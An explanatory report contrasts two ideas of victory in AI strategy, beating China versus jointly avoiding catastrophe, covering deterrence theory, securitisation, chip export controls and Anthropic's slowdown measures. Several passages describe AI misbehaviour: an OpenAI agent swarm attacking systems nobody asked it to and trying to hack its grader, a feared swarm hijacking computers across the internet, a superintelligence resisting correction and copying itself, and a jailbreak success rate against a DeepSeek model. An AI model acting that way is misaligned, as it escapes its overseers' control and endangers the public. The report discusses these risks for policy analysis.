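# Beating a rival or escaping a shared danger: two ideas of victory in AI strategy

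## What winning means in war and in AI strategy

People who plan for advanced artificial intelligence use the word "winning" in two senses. Writers on national security usually mean that one country, most often the United States, stays ahead of a rival, most often China. Writers on AI safety usually mean that humanity gets through the arrival of very capable AI without a catastrophe, and that catastrophe may involve no enemy. Both groups are planning for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches capable humans at most cognitive tasks, and superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds them.

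The two senses can lead to opposite advice. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said that the industry should slow down to give safety measures time to catch up. When a reporter asked President Donald Trump about the idea the next day, he answered that the United States was ahead of China and should stay there "because whoever wins AI wins", as Superville and Tang reported in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). Someone who fears an AI system that nobody can control may see a slowdown as more time to prevent one, while someone who fears a Chinese lead may see it as a chance for China to overtake the United States.

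Neither Trump nor Amodei held the position in a pure form. Trump also argued that winning would help deal with the risks. Amodei, according to The News International's *Is AI race with China makes safety second priority?* (2026), wanted the United States to slow down only as much as it could without letting China catch up. One person can hold both ideas of winning but still has to decide which takes priority when they conflict.

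### Victory over an opponent

The older meaning of victory comes from war, where there is an opponent with a will of its own, the contest ends, and success is measured against the other side.

The will matters most to Bartholomees (2008), in *Theory of Victory*. Bartholomees, a historian at the US Army War College, starts from the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz and turns a remark of his into a formula:

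R = M × W

In the formula R = M × W, R is the enemy's power of resistance, M is the total means at the enemy's disposal and W is the strength of the enemy's will. Reducing either M or W to zero would end the resistance. Bartholomees thinks that M never reaches zero, because some soldier with a knife will always be ready to fight on, and concludes that victory in war is about breaking the enemy's will. Floods and software faults have no will, so they can't be defeated this way.

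Clausewitz's own account of victory covers the other two features. He wrote that the defeated enemy loses more material strength than the victor, loses morale, and openly admits both by giving up its intentions. The first condition compares the two sides' losses, and the admission, usually a surrender or a treaty, ends the contest.

However, Bartholomees infers from the 1973 war between Egypt and Israel that one side can win big without the other losing at all. Egypt ended the war in a bad military position, with one of its two attacking armies cut off, yet President Sadat could persuade Egyptians that they had won, because they had crossed the Suez Canal and stood up to the Israelis. The economist Thomas Schelling had already gone further in 1960, defining winning as gaining by one's own values, whatever the adversary gains. By this definition two rivals can both win or both lose, so the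 safety writers' use of the word no longer looks like a misuse.

The United States and China are competing over AI, but there is no agreed point at which the competition ends. Axios' *AI's global race in the dark* (2025) pointed out that "Build a bomb before Hitler" and "put a man on the moon" were goals people could understand, while AI companies can offer only "smarter than people", which no two of them agree on. The Trump administration nevertheless called its 2025 action plan "Winning the AI Race". *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026) attacks the plan's premise that there is a single finish line and a single victor.

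An AI race would have a finish line if the winner gained a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all others. If the first superintelligence conferred that advantage at once, second place would be worth very little. A writer for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, doubts that it would, because Chinese laboratories follow American ones closely and the United States could not keep its monopoly on the atomic bomb either. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that if the advantage is real, the race is extremely dangerous on the racers' own assumptions, because it raises the risk of war between great powers, of losing control of the AI and of damage to liberal democracy. A state that expects its rival to gain the power to dominate it has a reason to act before that happens.

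### When success is a war that does not happen

Nuclear weapons upset the military idea of victory almost immediately. Brodie (1946), in *Implications for Military Policy*, reasoned that an aggressor facing atomic retaliation would suffer more physical destruction, even if it won, than any defeated nation in history, so no victory would be worth it. He wrote that the main purpose of the American military had until then been to win wars, but "from now on its chief purpose must be to avert them."

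Deterrence requires only a good chance of retaliation, or an opponent's belief that there is one. It still involves an opponent, because it depends on someone's expectations, but which side has more bombs matters little. There is also no final victory, since success means avoiding war year after year.

The strategist Colin Gray argued in *Nuclear Strategy* (1979) that deterrence might fail, and that a president would then have to choose between surrendering and going on without a clear strategy. Gray wanted what he called a theory of victory, even for nuclear war. Talking about victory in such a war was close to taboo. President Kennedy had said during the Cuban missile crisis that the fruits of victory in a worldwide nuclear war would be ashes. Roberts (2020), in *On Theories of Victory, Red and Blue*, has since revived the phrase for limited regional wars against Russia or China, while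 accepting that nobody can win an all-out nuclear war in any meaningful sense.

### Theories of victory, with and without an enemy

A theory of victory describes what success would be and how a given strategy is supposed to achieve it. Roberts starts from the dictionary definition, "a plausible set of principles for overcoming an enemy", but also asks for an explicit causal argument linking actions to outcomes, which planners can test in wargames. Without that argument, a strategy may be a loose collection of initiatives that planners hope will work.

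Some of Roberts's colleagues preferred "theory of success", arguing that national strategy rarely aims to defeat anyone. Roberts accepts that term for grand strategy but keeps "victory" for militarised conflicts in which one side's gain is the other's loss. By that distinction, people who worry about AI catastrophe should have "theories of success", but they adopted the word "victory" instead.

The fullest early statement of a theory of victory for AI governance is a 2024 post by Katzke and Bullock for the research group Convergence Analysis. Others in the field had used the term occasionally, but Katzke and Bullock defined it and gave it a goal. That goal is existential security, a lasting condition in which the risk of human extinction or permanent collapse is negligible. Their theory has two components, an "endgame", which is the secure condition itself, and a strategy for reaching it.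 The word "endgame" comes from chess, a game between two players, but their definition doesn't include an opponent. One of the main dangers they list is loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop advanced AI systems. Misaligned AI, which pursues goals its makers and users did not intend, could cause such a loss of control, and the country that built the system would be harmed along with everyone else.

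Katzke and Bullock set tests for both the endgame and the strategy. The endgame must keep the risk low for a very long time and leave humanity free to choose its future, so a safe but permanent tyranny fails. The strategy must be plausible and tell people what to do, which rules out hoping for a lucky technical barrier. Both should hold up under different assumptions about how fast AI develops and how hard it is to make safe.

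They demand a negligible risk because risk accumulates. If the risk were a constant 1 per cent a year, for example, the chance of getting through a century would be 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 per cent, and the chance of getting through five centuries would be below 1 per cent. Nuclear deterrence fails their test because it has to keep working, and it works only while the nuclear powers behave roughly as rational agents. Their numerical standard, an expected time to failure of several hundreds or thousands of years, is milder than "negligible" suggests. At a constant rate, a thousand years means a risk of 0.1 per cent a year, which still comes to nearly 10 per cent over a century, so lasting security needs a risk that keeps falling.

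They discuss three candidate theories without choosing between them:

- A moratorium, in which states jointly prevent AI development beyond some threshold. It needs unprecedented coordination and tight control of computing power.
- An "AI leviathan", a single well-controlled AI system, or an agency equipped with one, that enforces limits on everyone else. Mistakes in its construction might be permanent.
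- Defensive acceleration, in which governments and companies push protective technologies ahead of dangerous ones. Nobody can always tell in advance which are which.

The leviathan combines the two ideas of winning, because a country might try to beat its rivals in order to impose safety on them. Katzke and Bullock find a precedent in the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who suggested just after Hiroshima that the United States use its temporary monopoly to force other countries to disarm, by war if necessary. Their test for when such a plan is worthwhile has a flaw. They reject the leviathan if the first powerful system is more likely to pursue problematic goals than a moratorium is to succeed. If the chance of problematic goals is 30 per cent and the moratorium's chance of success is 20 per cent, they would choose the moratorium, even though the leviathan has a 70 per cent chance of avoiding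 that danger. The test should instead compare the chance of problematic goals with the moratorium's chance of failure.

The term has since become common in the field, and BlueDot Impact's *Visions of Victory*, a course unit on AI governance, lists the post as reading. *Strategic Visions in AI Governance*, by Delaney, Kostylew and colleagues, compares nine high-level plans for dealing with three dangers: takeover by misaligned AI, war arising from competition over AI, and the concentration of power in a small group. Better cybersecurity at AI companies looks desirable under almost all nine, but whether a longer American lead over China counts as progress depends on the theory of victory. Such a lead looks less valuable in plans that try to preserve an international balance of power.

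### Frames and securitisation

A frame is a way of presenting a problem that defines the danger, whom it threatens and what would solve it. Quaggin (2026), in *US officials fear ‘supervillain’ China pulling ahead in AI race*, reported that American officials cast the United States as the superhero of the contest and China as the villain. In this rivalry frame, the danger is a Chinese lead, it threatens the United States, and the solution is to stay ahead. In 2023, AI researchers and executives used a shared-risk frame in a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In that frame, all sides face the danger and escape or suffer it together.

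In international relations, securitisation is the process by which people come to accept an issue as a threat to survival that justifies extraordinary measures. The thing whose survival is at stake is called the referent object. Suppose a head teacher tells parents that intruders threaten the pupils' lives, and asks to lock the gates and search bags without the usual consultation. The pupils are the referent object and the parents are the audience. The head succeeds in securitising the school gate only if the parents agree. In *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) stress that securitisation shows that people were persuaded of a threat, but leaves open whether the threat was real.

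In AI strategy, the referent object, meaning the thing to be protected, may be a nation or humanity. Scholars use the term macrosecuritisation when lesser security issues are grouped under a global danger. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells examined 25 American texts from government bodies, technical organisations and the press, and found two kinds of language in the government texts. Threat language combines a clear antagonist and a sense of urgency with a case for exceptional measures. Risk language concerns diffuse future harms, often with no defined "other", and leads towards precaution and regulation. The technical organisations mostly treated AI as a danger to humanity.

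Across the whole set of texts, the theme "adversary" occurred together with "militarization" 18 times and with "regulation" once, while "catastrophic" occurred with "regulation" 19 times and never with "militarization". The set contains only 25 texts, which the researchers selected themselves, so the counts are suggestive evidence about which ideas appear together in American documents. They do not show whether the wording produced the policies.

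### What AI writers borrow from the Cold War

Both sides borrow much of their vocabulary from nuclear history. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on that history for lessons about AI. Some adapt deterrence. Mutual assured destruction, in which each superpower could destroy the other even after being attacked, becomes "mutual assured AI malfunction", in which rivals hold back from a bid for superintelligence because each could sabotage the other's AI infrastructure. Others adapt non-proliferation and propose controlling advanced chips much as inspectors control uranium. Still others propose an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency, or revisit the Baruch Plan, the failed American proposal of 1946 to put dangerous nuclear activities under an international body. The Palme Commission's doctrine that adversaries can be safe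 only with each other, which matters later in this report, also dates from the Cold War.

The most useful borrowed concept for understanding rivalry is the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make another less safe and provoke a response, even if neither wants a conflict. Hatz describes a 2022 model by Stafford and colleagues that combines this dilemma with features of patent races, where the first to finish is rewarded and nobody knows how far away the finish is.

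According to Hatz, these scholars tend to agree that AI competition as a whole is not an arms race, primarily because an arms race concerns particular weapons, while AI is a general-purpose technology with uses across the economy. Many prefer the term "technology race", though they accept that an arms race in military uses of AI could take place within the wider competition. Giving up advanced AI, unlike giving up a missile, also means forgoing medical advances and economic growth, so Katzke and Bullock expect the case against building it to be harder to make than the case against the bomb.

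They also point to a difference with the opposite implication. Some scientists on the Manhattan Project, the wartime atomic bomb programme, speculated that a detonation might ignite the atmosphere. The worry proved unfounded, and no state since has had to fear that developing a nuclear weapon would itself cause a global catastrophe, but a state developing superintelligence has to consider that possibility. If loss of control is likely enough, building the system may be against the interest of every competitor, including the first to succeed.

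## The case for winning against China

Many who most want the United States to beat China at AI also believe that advanced AI could harm the country that builds it. They think the same technology would be worse in the hands of the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), and that China will go on building it whatever Americans do. The fullest recent statement of their case is Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026), which compares two futures. In one, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones. In the other, the gap is a few months, and China makes up for it by putting AI to use faster. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and has a commercial interest in the restrictions it asks for, but people in Washington were making the argument well before the company did.

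### How the case developed

In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, led by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, warned that the United States was not ready for Chinese competition. It called for a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI and tighter controls on exports of chipmaking equipment, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Few of the commission's recommendations depended on believing that AGI was near. In October 2022 the Biden administration imposed sweeping controls on the sale of advanced chips to China.

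That belief spread among officials after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, along with the ideas that AGI would arrive suddenly and that whoever had it first would dominate for good. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, based a strategy on these ideas in his long essay "Situational Awareness", published in June 2024. He wrote that the free world's survival was at stake and called for a trillion-dollar programme of data centres and power plants. He called this outlook "AGI realism" and gave it three tenets: superintelligence is a matter of national security, America must lead, and America must not botch the job. The last tenet reflects his concern about misaligned AI, and he saw an American lead as the way to deal with that danger.

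Amodei's essay "Machines of Loving Grace", from October 2024, proposed that a coalition of democracies win by building AI quickly and keeping key chips from their rivals. Amodei credited this "entente" strategy to a draft from the RAND research institute. As Transformer describes it, authoritarian countries could liberalise and share in the economic benefits, or face a superior military equipped with AI. A month later the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, proposed a national effort, "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026).

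The Trump administration continued to treat AI as a race but changed what winning meant. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 begins by declaring a race for global dominance in AI and proposes to win it by removing regulation, building data centres faster, buying more AI for the government and spreading American technology abroad. Several officials behind the policy doubted that AGI was close. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction and said events had proved it wrong.

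### The argument step by step

The argument begins with the claim that a lead in AI brings power over other countries. The strong version says that the winner gains a decisive strategic advantage. Anthropic defends a weaker version, warning that the word "race" can wrongly suggest a finish line and describing a continuing contest over who sets the rules for AI. It argues that a lead would still matter because a government can deploy a new model's military abilities within weeks, and because AI speeds up research on chips, biotechnology and materials. The lead may also grow over time, because a laboratory with more computing power can run more experiments and so find better algorithms, and its better models then help to build their successors.

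Anthropic's main example is its own Mythos Preview, a model that can find software vulnerabilities and combine them into attacks without human help. Anthropic gave it to selected partners in April 2026, and Firefox's developers used it to fix more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. If a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the CCP could have used it to attack American infrastructure before anyone had fixed the vulnerabilities.

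Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, replies that people who fear a Chinese "lead in AI" seldom say what the lead is in. The United States might have the model that solves the hardest mathematics problems while China has AI working in more factories. AI-controlled drones also require minerals, engineers and assembly lines, which a country can lack even if its models score highest on benchmarks. This objection weakens general claims about military domination more than it weakens the Mythos example. Bauschard accepts that a gap matters if one side can carry out cyberattacks that the other cannot detect or recover from, and Mythos might have opened such a gap, at least until the defenders caught up.

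The second step is that an authoritarian winner could use AI to entrench its rule. Dictators have always needed people to watch and arrest others, and those people can refuse. Anthropic argues that powerful AI may remove this limit, and points to Xinjiang, where Chinese security agencies already use facial recognition and biometric data on a scale that human officers could not manage. If automated repression makes a regime impossible to overthrow, a loss to that regime could be permanent. Safety writers have reason to worry about this too, since a stable tyranny fails Katzke and Bullock's test for an acceptable endgame.

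The step also depends on an American winner being different. Rendall and colleagues agree that superintelligence could support lasting totalitarian rule, but they point out that an American monopoly could also empower a dictator at home. Elections and courts give some reason to expect better of the United States, but only as long as they can restrain whoever controls the system. A technology that frees a ruler from dependence on other people would weaken that restraint in any country.

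Amodei argues that democracies should slow down by no more than their lead over China, because restraint by one side does not bind the other. In a passage Bauschard quotes, he warns that Chinese projects would run the alignment risks "that US companies are carefully preventing", and that even if they escaped those risks, they could dominate democracies militarily.

Anthropic has some evidence that Chinese laboratories take less care. Only 3 of 13 leading ones had published any results of safety evaluations by 2025. When American government testers used a common trick for getting round a model's safeguards, a model from China's DeepSeek complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, against 8 per cent for American models. These figures are much better evidence about whether criminals and terrorists can misuse a model than about whether a developer could keep control of a far more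 capable one. The American record on control is poor. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) describes an incident that helped persuade him that the industry must slow down. A swarm of AI agents from OpenAI, an American company, attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to hack the program that was grading them. Amodei adds that similar but milder incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

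The claim about restraint also fits awkwardly with Anthropic's account of how China keeps up. Anthropic says that Chinese laboratories stay close through smuggled chips, rented access to chips abroad, and distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. If Chinese developers depend that heavily on copying, an American slowdown would slow them down too, because they would have less to copy. They could still use the time to close the remaining gap, so the United States would lose some of its lead, but it might lose less than a month for every month of delay.

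Proponents conclude from these premises that the better side must lead. Individual companies reason the same way. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, illustrates the reasoning with figures. If things have an 80 per cent chance of going well when you build the technology quickly, and a 60 per cent chance when someone else in the race does, then stopping alone makes a good outcome less likely.

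But the 60 per cent may itself depend on whether you are racing. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field". If you have an even chance of finishing first, staying in the race gives a 70 per cent chance of a good outcome, halfway between 80 and 60. If leaving would let the others relax enough to raise their chance from 60 to 75 per cent, you would do better to leave. The case for leading therefore depends on how much the leader hurries everyone else, as well as on who is more careful.

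### Three kinds of winning and the dispute over chips

People who agree that America must win disagree about what it should win, and so about what the government should do.

| Meaning of winning | Who holds it | What it calls for | Effect of selling advanced chips to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching AGI first | Aschenbrenner, the US-China commission | Concentrated computing power and strict protection of the best models | Helps the rival to reach AGI |
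| Military superiority | Supporters of the entente, defence companies | Weapons, factories and quick adoption by the armed forces | Strengthens China's forces if the chips or the models trained on them reach the military |
| The world running on American technology | David Sacks, Nvidia | Exports and light regulation | Keeps Chinese developers dependent on American suppliers |

Sacks, who was the White House's lead official on AI, said that winning means that "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". The stack includes everything from chips to software and technical standards. By this measure, a Chinese company that trains its models on Nvidia chips is a customer, and banning sales to it gives the business to a Chinese chipmaker. According to Transformer, Nvidia has called the export controls misguided on similar grounds. Chhabra (2025), who had advised the Biden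 White House on technology, took the opposite view in Senate testimony for Anthropic, calling access to advanced chips and the tools for making them the most significant controllable factor that could let the CCP close the gap.

A chip sale to China can count as a victory or a defeat, depending on the goal. When the Trump administration allowed Nvidia to ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions, Rendall and colleagues saw this as a sign that the government was not consistently racing. The decision looks more consistent if the goal was market share.

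The dispute over denying China chips rests partly on a factual disagreement about how soon AGI will arrive. If it is two or three years away, denying China chips now could decide which country builds it first, and the state of China's chip industry in 2035 matters little. If AGI is distant or will never be a single event, China has time to replace the missing chips, and the United States may lose both its lead and its Chinese customers.

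The other disagreement is whether the controls make China build its own chip industry faster. Anthropic answers that Beijing started its big investment programmes years before the controls, and that the results are still poor. It cites an estimate that Huawei will produce 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. It also quotes Chinese executives who complain about the shortage, one of whom dismissed the idea that imports would slow self-sufficiency. This is good evidence that the controls hurt Chinese laboratories now, but weaker evidence against Sacks, who is worried about who supplies the world's chips in the long run.

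Anthropic tries to achieve both goals by keeping chips from China and selling American AI to everyone else. The two policies conflict in third countries. China's Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly trained their flagship models on American chips in Southeast Asian data centres. The export rules at the time allowed this because they covered the sale of chips but not their remote use. Every data centre that American companies equip abroad extends the American stack, but also gives Chinese laboratories another place where they might rent computing time. Exporters can reduce that risk by checking who their customers' customers are, but this makes their product less attractive than a Chinese one sold without such checks.

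A country could also achieve the other two aims without gaining military superiority. Anthropic accepts that China could make up for slightly weaker models by putting AI to use faster across its economy and security services. It reports that the Chinese military already uses DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. A country could therefore reach AGI first and still be slower to equip its army. The remedy is procurement and manufacturing, which would compete with a central AGI project for money, electricity and engineers.

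### Whether a lead can pay for safety

Safety writers should be most interested in the claim that a lead gives a country more time for safety work. Aschenbrenner argued that when AI began to improve itself rapidly, a country well ahead could use part of its lead for extra work on alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals its makers intend, while a country only just ahead would not have the time. Anthropic similarly argues that in a close race, companies would feel pressure to release models without prudent safety measures, and governments would hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind.

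A lead over China can give the leader time for safety work. If the leader is L months ahead and pauses for S months while its rival continues at the same speed, its lead shrinks to L − S months, so it stays ahead as long as S is smaller than L. Whether this helps depends on how long the lead is and how much time the safety work takes.

Amodei wrote in September 2026 that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, provided that researchers spent it on alignment. He thinks a pause would have achieved little in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, whereas researchers can learn a great deal from current models about how AI goes wrong. But a year or two is at least as long as the American lead over Chinese models, which he puts at rarely more than 6 to 12 months.

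Amodei wants to lengthen the US lead. The September essay asked Washington not to sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to foreign data centres. *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes his forecast that such measures would widen the lead significantly over the next 3 to 5 years. Anthropic's target is a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. But the September essay also warned that within 6 to 12 months a misaligned swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers. If that is right, the first serious danger could arrive in 2027, before the United States has the lead that is supposed to make the danger manageable.

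Rendall and colleagues criticize the plan on different grounds, writing that Aschenbrenner seemed to assume the United States could reach superintelligence without China starting a preventive war, and could then either intimidate China into accepting an American safety regime or disarm it with tolerable losses. The plan also assumed that the US government would want to use its lead to work on safety.

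They are careful about the first assumption and give several reasons why China might not strike. Its leaders may regard superintelligence as science fiction, an attack on data centres or a cyberattack might not work, and the United States has nuclear weapons. But they think a state might still risk nuclear war if it could see its rival's AI improving itself explosively. They also think a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more dangerous, because much of the world's supply of advanced chips is made there. The difficulty for the plan is that a longer lead gives the leader more time for safety work but also gives the other side more reason to act before the lead becomes permanent. The other side might also turn to sabotage short of war, which some strategists would make into a system of deterrence.

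On the second assumption, Rendall and colleagues say that the Trump administration has pursued global dominance in AI while showing little concern for alignment. Trump's answer to Amodei in September, that whoever wins AI wins, supports this claim. But Amodei notes that the White House has since set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and that a White House accord on superintelligence recommended placing independent evaluators inside AI companies. Neither measure would reduce the American lead, so the administration has not yet shown that it would let China catch up by six months for the sake of safety.

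A lead might also give the United States leverage in negotiations. Anthropic thinks safety talks with China are most likely to succeed when the United States is far ahead. In a discouraging first response, China's commerce ministry called Amodei's September essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI", according to *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). Chinese commentators objected that Amodei wanted China's cooperation in slowing AI down while openly trying to widen the American lead.

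Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expects China to refuse any deal on the pace of AI that leaves it permanently in second place. Salib still wants the United States to be ready to threaten trade restrictions to bring about a deal that binds both countries. On this view, American strength helps get China to negotiate, but the United States must then be willing to give up some of its advantage in the agreement, which is hard to reconcile with a strategy that aims to keep that advantage.

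### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic has provided a small test of whether anyone will give up part of a lead. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that the company had delayed training its next model (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The delay applies to pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, and lasts at least six weeks, from November to January. In the passage StanislavKrym reproduces, Amodei says that Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy. He also says that no incident prompted the delay.

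Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead over another American company, and between 12 and 23 per cent of the 6 to 12 month lead over China. Because its nearest rivals are American, a company that slows down alone mostly falls behind them. The country's lead over China hardly changes, because another American company can take the lead, and for the same reason the country gains hardly any time. To use the national lead, the leading companies have to slow down together. Amodei made such coordination the second step of the September plan and acknowledged that some forms of it face legal obstacles and would need the government's support.

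*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates how long a six-week delay to Anthropic's next pretraining run would postpone dangerous AI capabilities. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that models how quickly AI could take over the work of improving AI. The group's model gives a median of 2 to 3 days, about 5 to 7 per cent of the delay. The effect is small because Anthropic's staff can keep improving their methods and existing models while the pretraining run waits. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect, but a figure several times larger would still be only a week or two.

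The model gives better results for a different measure in the same announcement. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help develop more capable ones. The group estimates that keeping to this rule throughout the period in which AI rapidly speeds up AI research would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei wants the law to require, would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. All of these estimates are medians from very wide ranges. They suggest that a slowdown gains more time by interrupting the process by which AI improves AI than by postponing one training run.

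The 2 to 3 days measure only how long the delay postpones danger. Anthropic also wanted its next model to be better aligned and harder to steal, and the delay could be worthwhile for those reasons even if the danger arrived on the same date. Stronger security also protects the lead, because a Chinese laboratory that stole the weights would catch up at once. Some LessWrong readers were less charitable, and one wondered whether Anthropic had simply finished a round of pretraining and would use the time and computing power for later stages of training, as it might have done anyway.

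In an earlier case, Anthropic held back its Mythos model for four months, according to an October statement by Amodei reported in *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026). Both episodes show that a leading company will sometimes give up commercial advantage for safety. They cannot show that the US government would do the same, or how the Chinese government would react to an American lead large enough to frighten it, the two points Rendall and colleagues raise.

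Lifland's larger disagreement with Amodei is about what to try first. Amodei would build up the United States' lead over China and then negotiate from it. Amodei regards stopping or pausing AI development as infeasible and undesirable, because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", because the benefits are great, and because safe AI seems possible. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed that safe AI was possible. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown, far more than any lead the United States has over China, and would therefore pause AI research as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, Lifland would have the United States resume, using its lead to go as slowly as it could without losing, and try to slow China down as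 well.

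## The case for avoiding catastrophe together

Lifland prefers a pause, with an American lead as the fallback. This order makes most sense if the largest danger comes from the technology itself. If an American laboratory lost control of a superintelligent system, neither the United States nor China would have won anything. People can hold this view while distrusting the Chinese government and thinking its rule harmful, as long as they think losing control is likely enough, and bad enough, to outweigh what either country could gain by being first.

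### Early statements of the view

Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts made an early version of this case in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). Someone who fears that a machine will seize control of the world can try to build another machine that seizes control sooner without destroying the world, or can try to stop people from building such machines at all. Grace thought the second response was obvious enough to deserve at least some consideration.

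In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories included the scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement names no country or policy, so people with opposite strategies could sign it, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who now wants a longer American lead in AI.

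That same month, Grace (2023) argued in *Moving Too Fast on AI Could Be Terrible for Humanity* that one side can pull ahead and win an ordinary arms race, but the winner of an AI race may be the AI. The essay, which Time ran as "AI Is Not an Arms Race", compares the competitors to people on thin ice with riches on the far side. They could all get across by stepping carefully. One of them sees that sprinting might break the ice under everybody, but expects to sprint more carefully than Bob, another competitor who might sprint anyway. Amodei reasons similarly about Chinese laboratories.

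AI companies are racing, and say so. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, calls this a fair objection but makes the narrower claim that going fast is not clearly good for the people doing it, even if they are selfish. A city could beat its neighbours to the Trojan horse and still be destroyed by the soldiers inside.

### Testing war's assumptions against loss of control

The military idea of victory assumes that the enemy has a will, that the fighting will end, and that success is measured against the other side. It usually also assumes that one side's gain is the other's loss. Losing control of AI fits some of these assumptions better than others.

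An AI system could destroy people without being hostile to them. Rendall and colleagues think the main worry is a superintelligence that harms us as a by-product of pursuing its goals, for example by using up resources we need. They quote Stephen Hawking's comparison with the manager of a hydroelectric project, who floods an anthill without hating ants. Before such a system exists, there is nobody to defeat or deter.

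A misaligned superintelligence might develop something like a hostile will. Almost any goal is easier to reach if nobody switches you off, so the system would have a reason to resist correction. It could copy itself across the internet or talk people into leaving it running. Rendall and colleagues also describe a possible security dilemma, in which humans and AI might each strike first for fear of the other. Some writers treat misaligned AI as humanity's common enemy because it could become hostile in this way. But Rendall and colleagues think people could stop such a system only before it became superintelligent, so breaking its will is not a promising theory of victory.

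The assumption that the race has a finish is weaker. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) point out in *Against racing to AGI* that a race needs a defined end, which is why nobody speaks of a GDP race. The only end they can find for an AI race is a decisive strategic advantage. But reaching AGI and keeping control of it would not end the danger. Even if the first AGI were harmless, a more powerful successor might not be. A government might also prevent misuse for years, then fail when the technology or the people in charge changed.

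Success here is a condition that people have to maintain. A constant yearly risk of 1 per cent means a 63 per cent chance of catastrophe within a century. If people instead halved the yearly risk every ten years, the chance of a catastrophe ever happening would be about 18 per cent.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes state risks, which accumulate for as long as the world stays in a dangerous condition, from step risks, which come with a particular transition. Nuclear war is a state risk, so the total risk grows with time. Building the first superintelligence is mostly a step risk, so delaying it reduces the danger if people use the time to prepare.

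Measuring success against a rival also overlooks much of the danger. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum borrow a simple model from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. In it, a developer's capability frontier is how powerful its systems are, and its safety range is how powerful they could become before it could no longer handle them safely. The developer is safe from its own systems as long as the frontier stays inside the range. A country could be inside or outside its range whether it is a year ahead of China or a year behind. Even a country inside its range could be endangered by systems built elsewhere, so each country needs its rivals to stay inside their ranges too.

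No state benefits when another loses control of a superintelligence, so Rendall and colleagues think every state has an incentive to share solutions to the alignment problem with its rivals. During the Cold War, the United States similarly gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, which hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

Loss of control would be a disaster for both countries, but a Chinese superintelligence that worked exactly as the CCP intended could be a triumph for the party and a disaster for the United States. Each country faces both the danger of losing control and the danger of being dominated, and a government that cares only about its own survival will ask which is more likely. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, American leaders see a 10 per cent chance of losing control if they build superintelligence and a 20 per cent chance that China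 will build it if they don't. If they think the two outcomes are equally bad, they will build it, even though they are risking everyone's extinction. An agreement that cut the chance of a Chinese project to 5 per cent would reverse their choice.

### The argument that racing defeats itself

Katzke and Futerman want to show that restraint serves a state's selfish interests. For the sake of argument, they accept the racers' beliefs that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states are well informed, rational and concerned above all with survival. They argue that a country that believes this still has to avoid war, loss of control and the collapse of its own democracy to benefit from winning.

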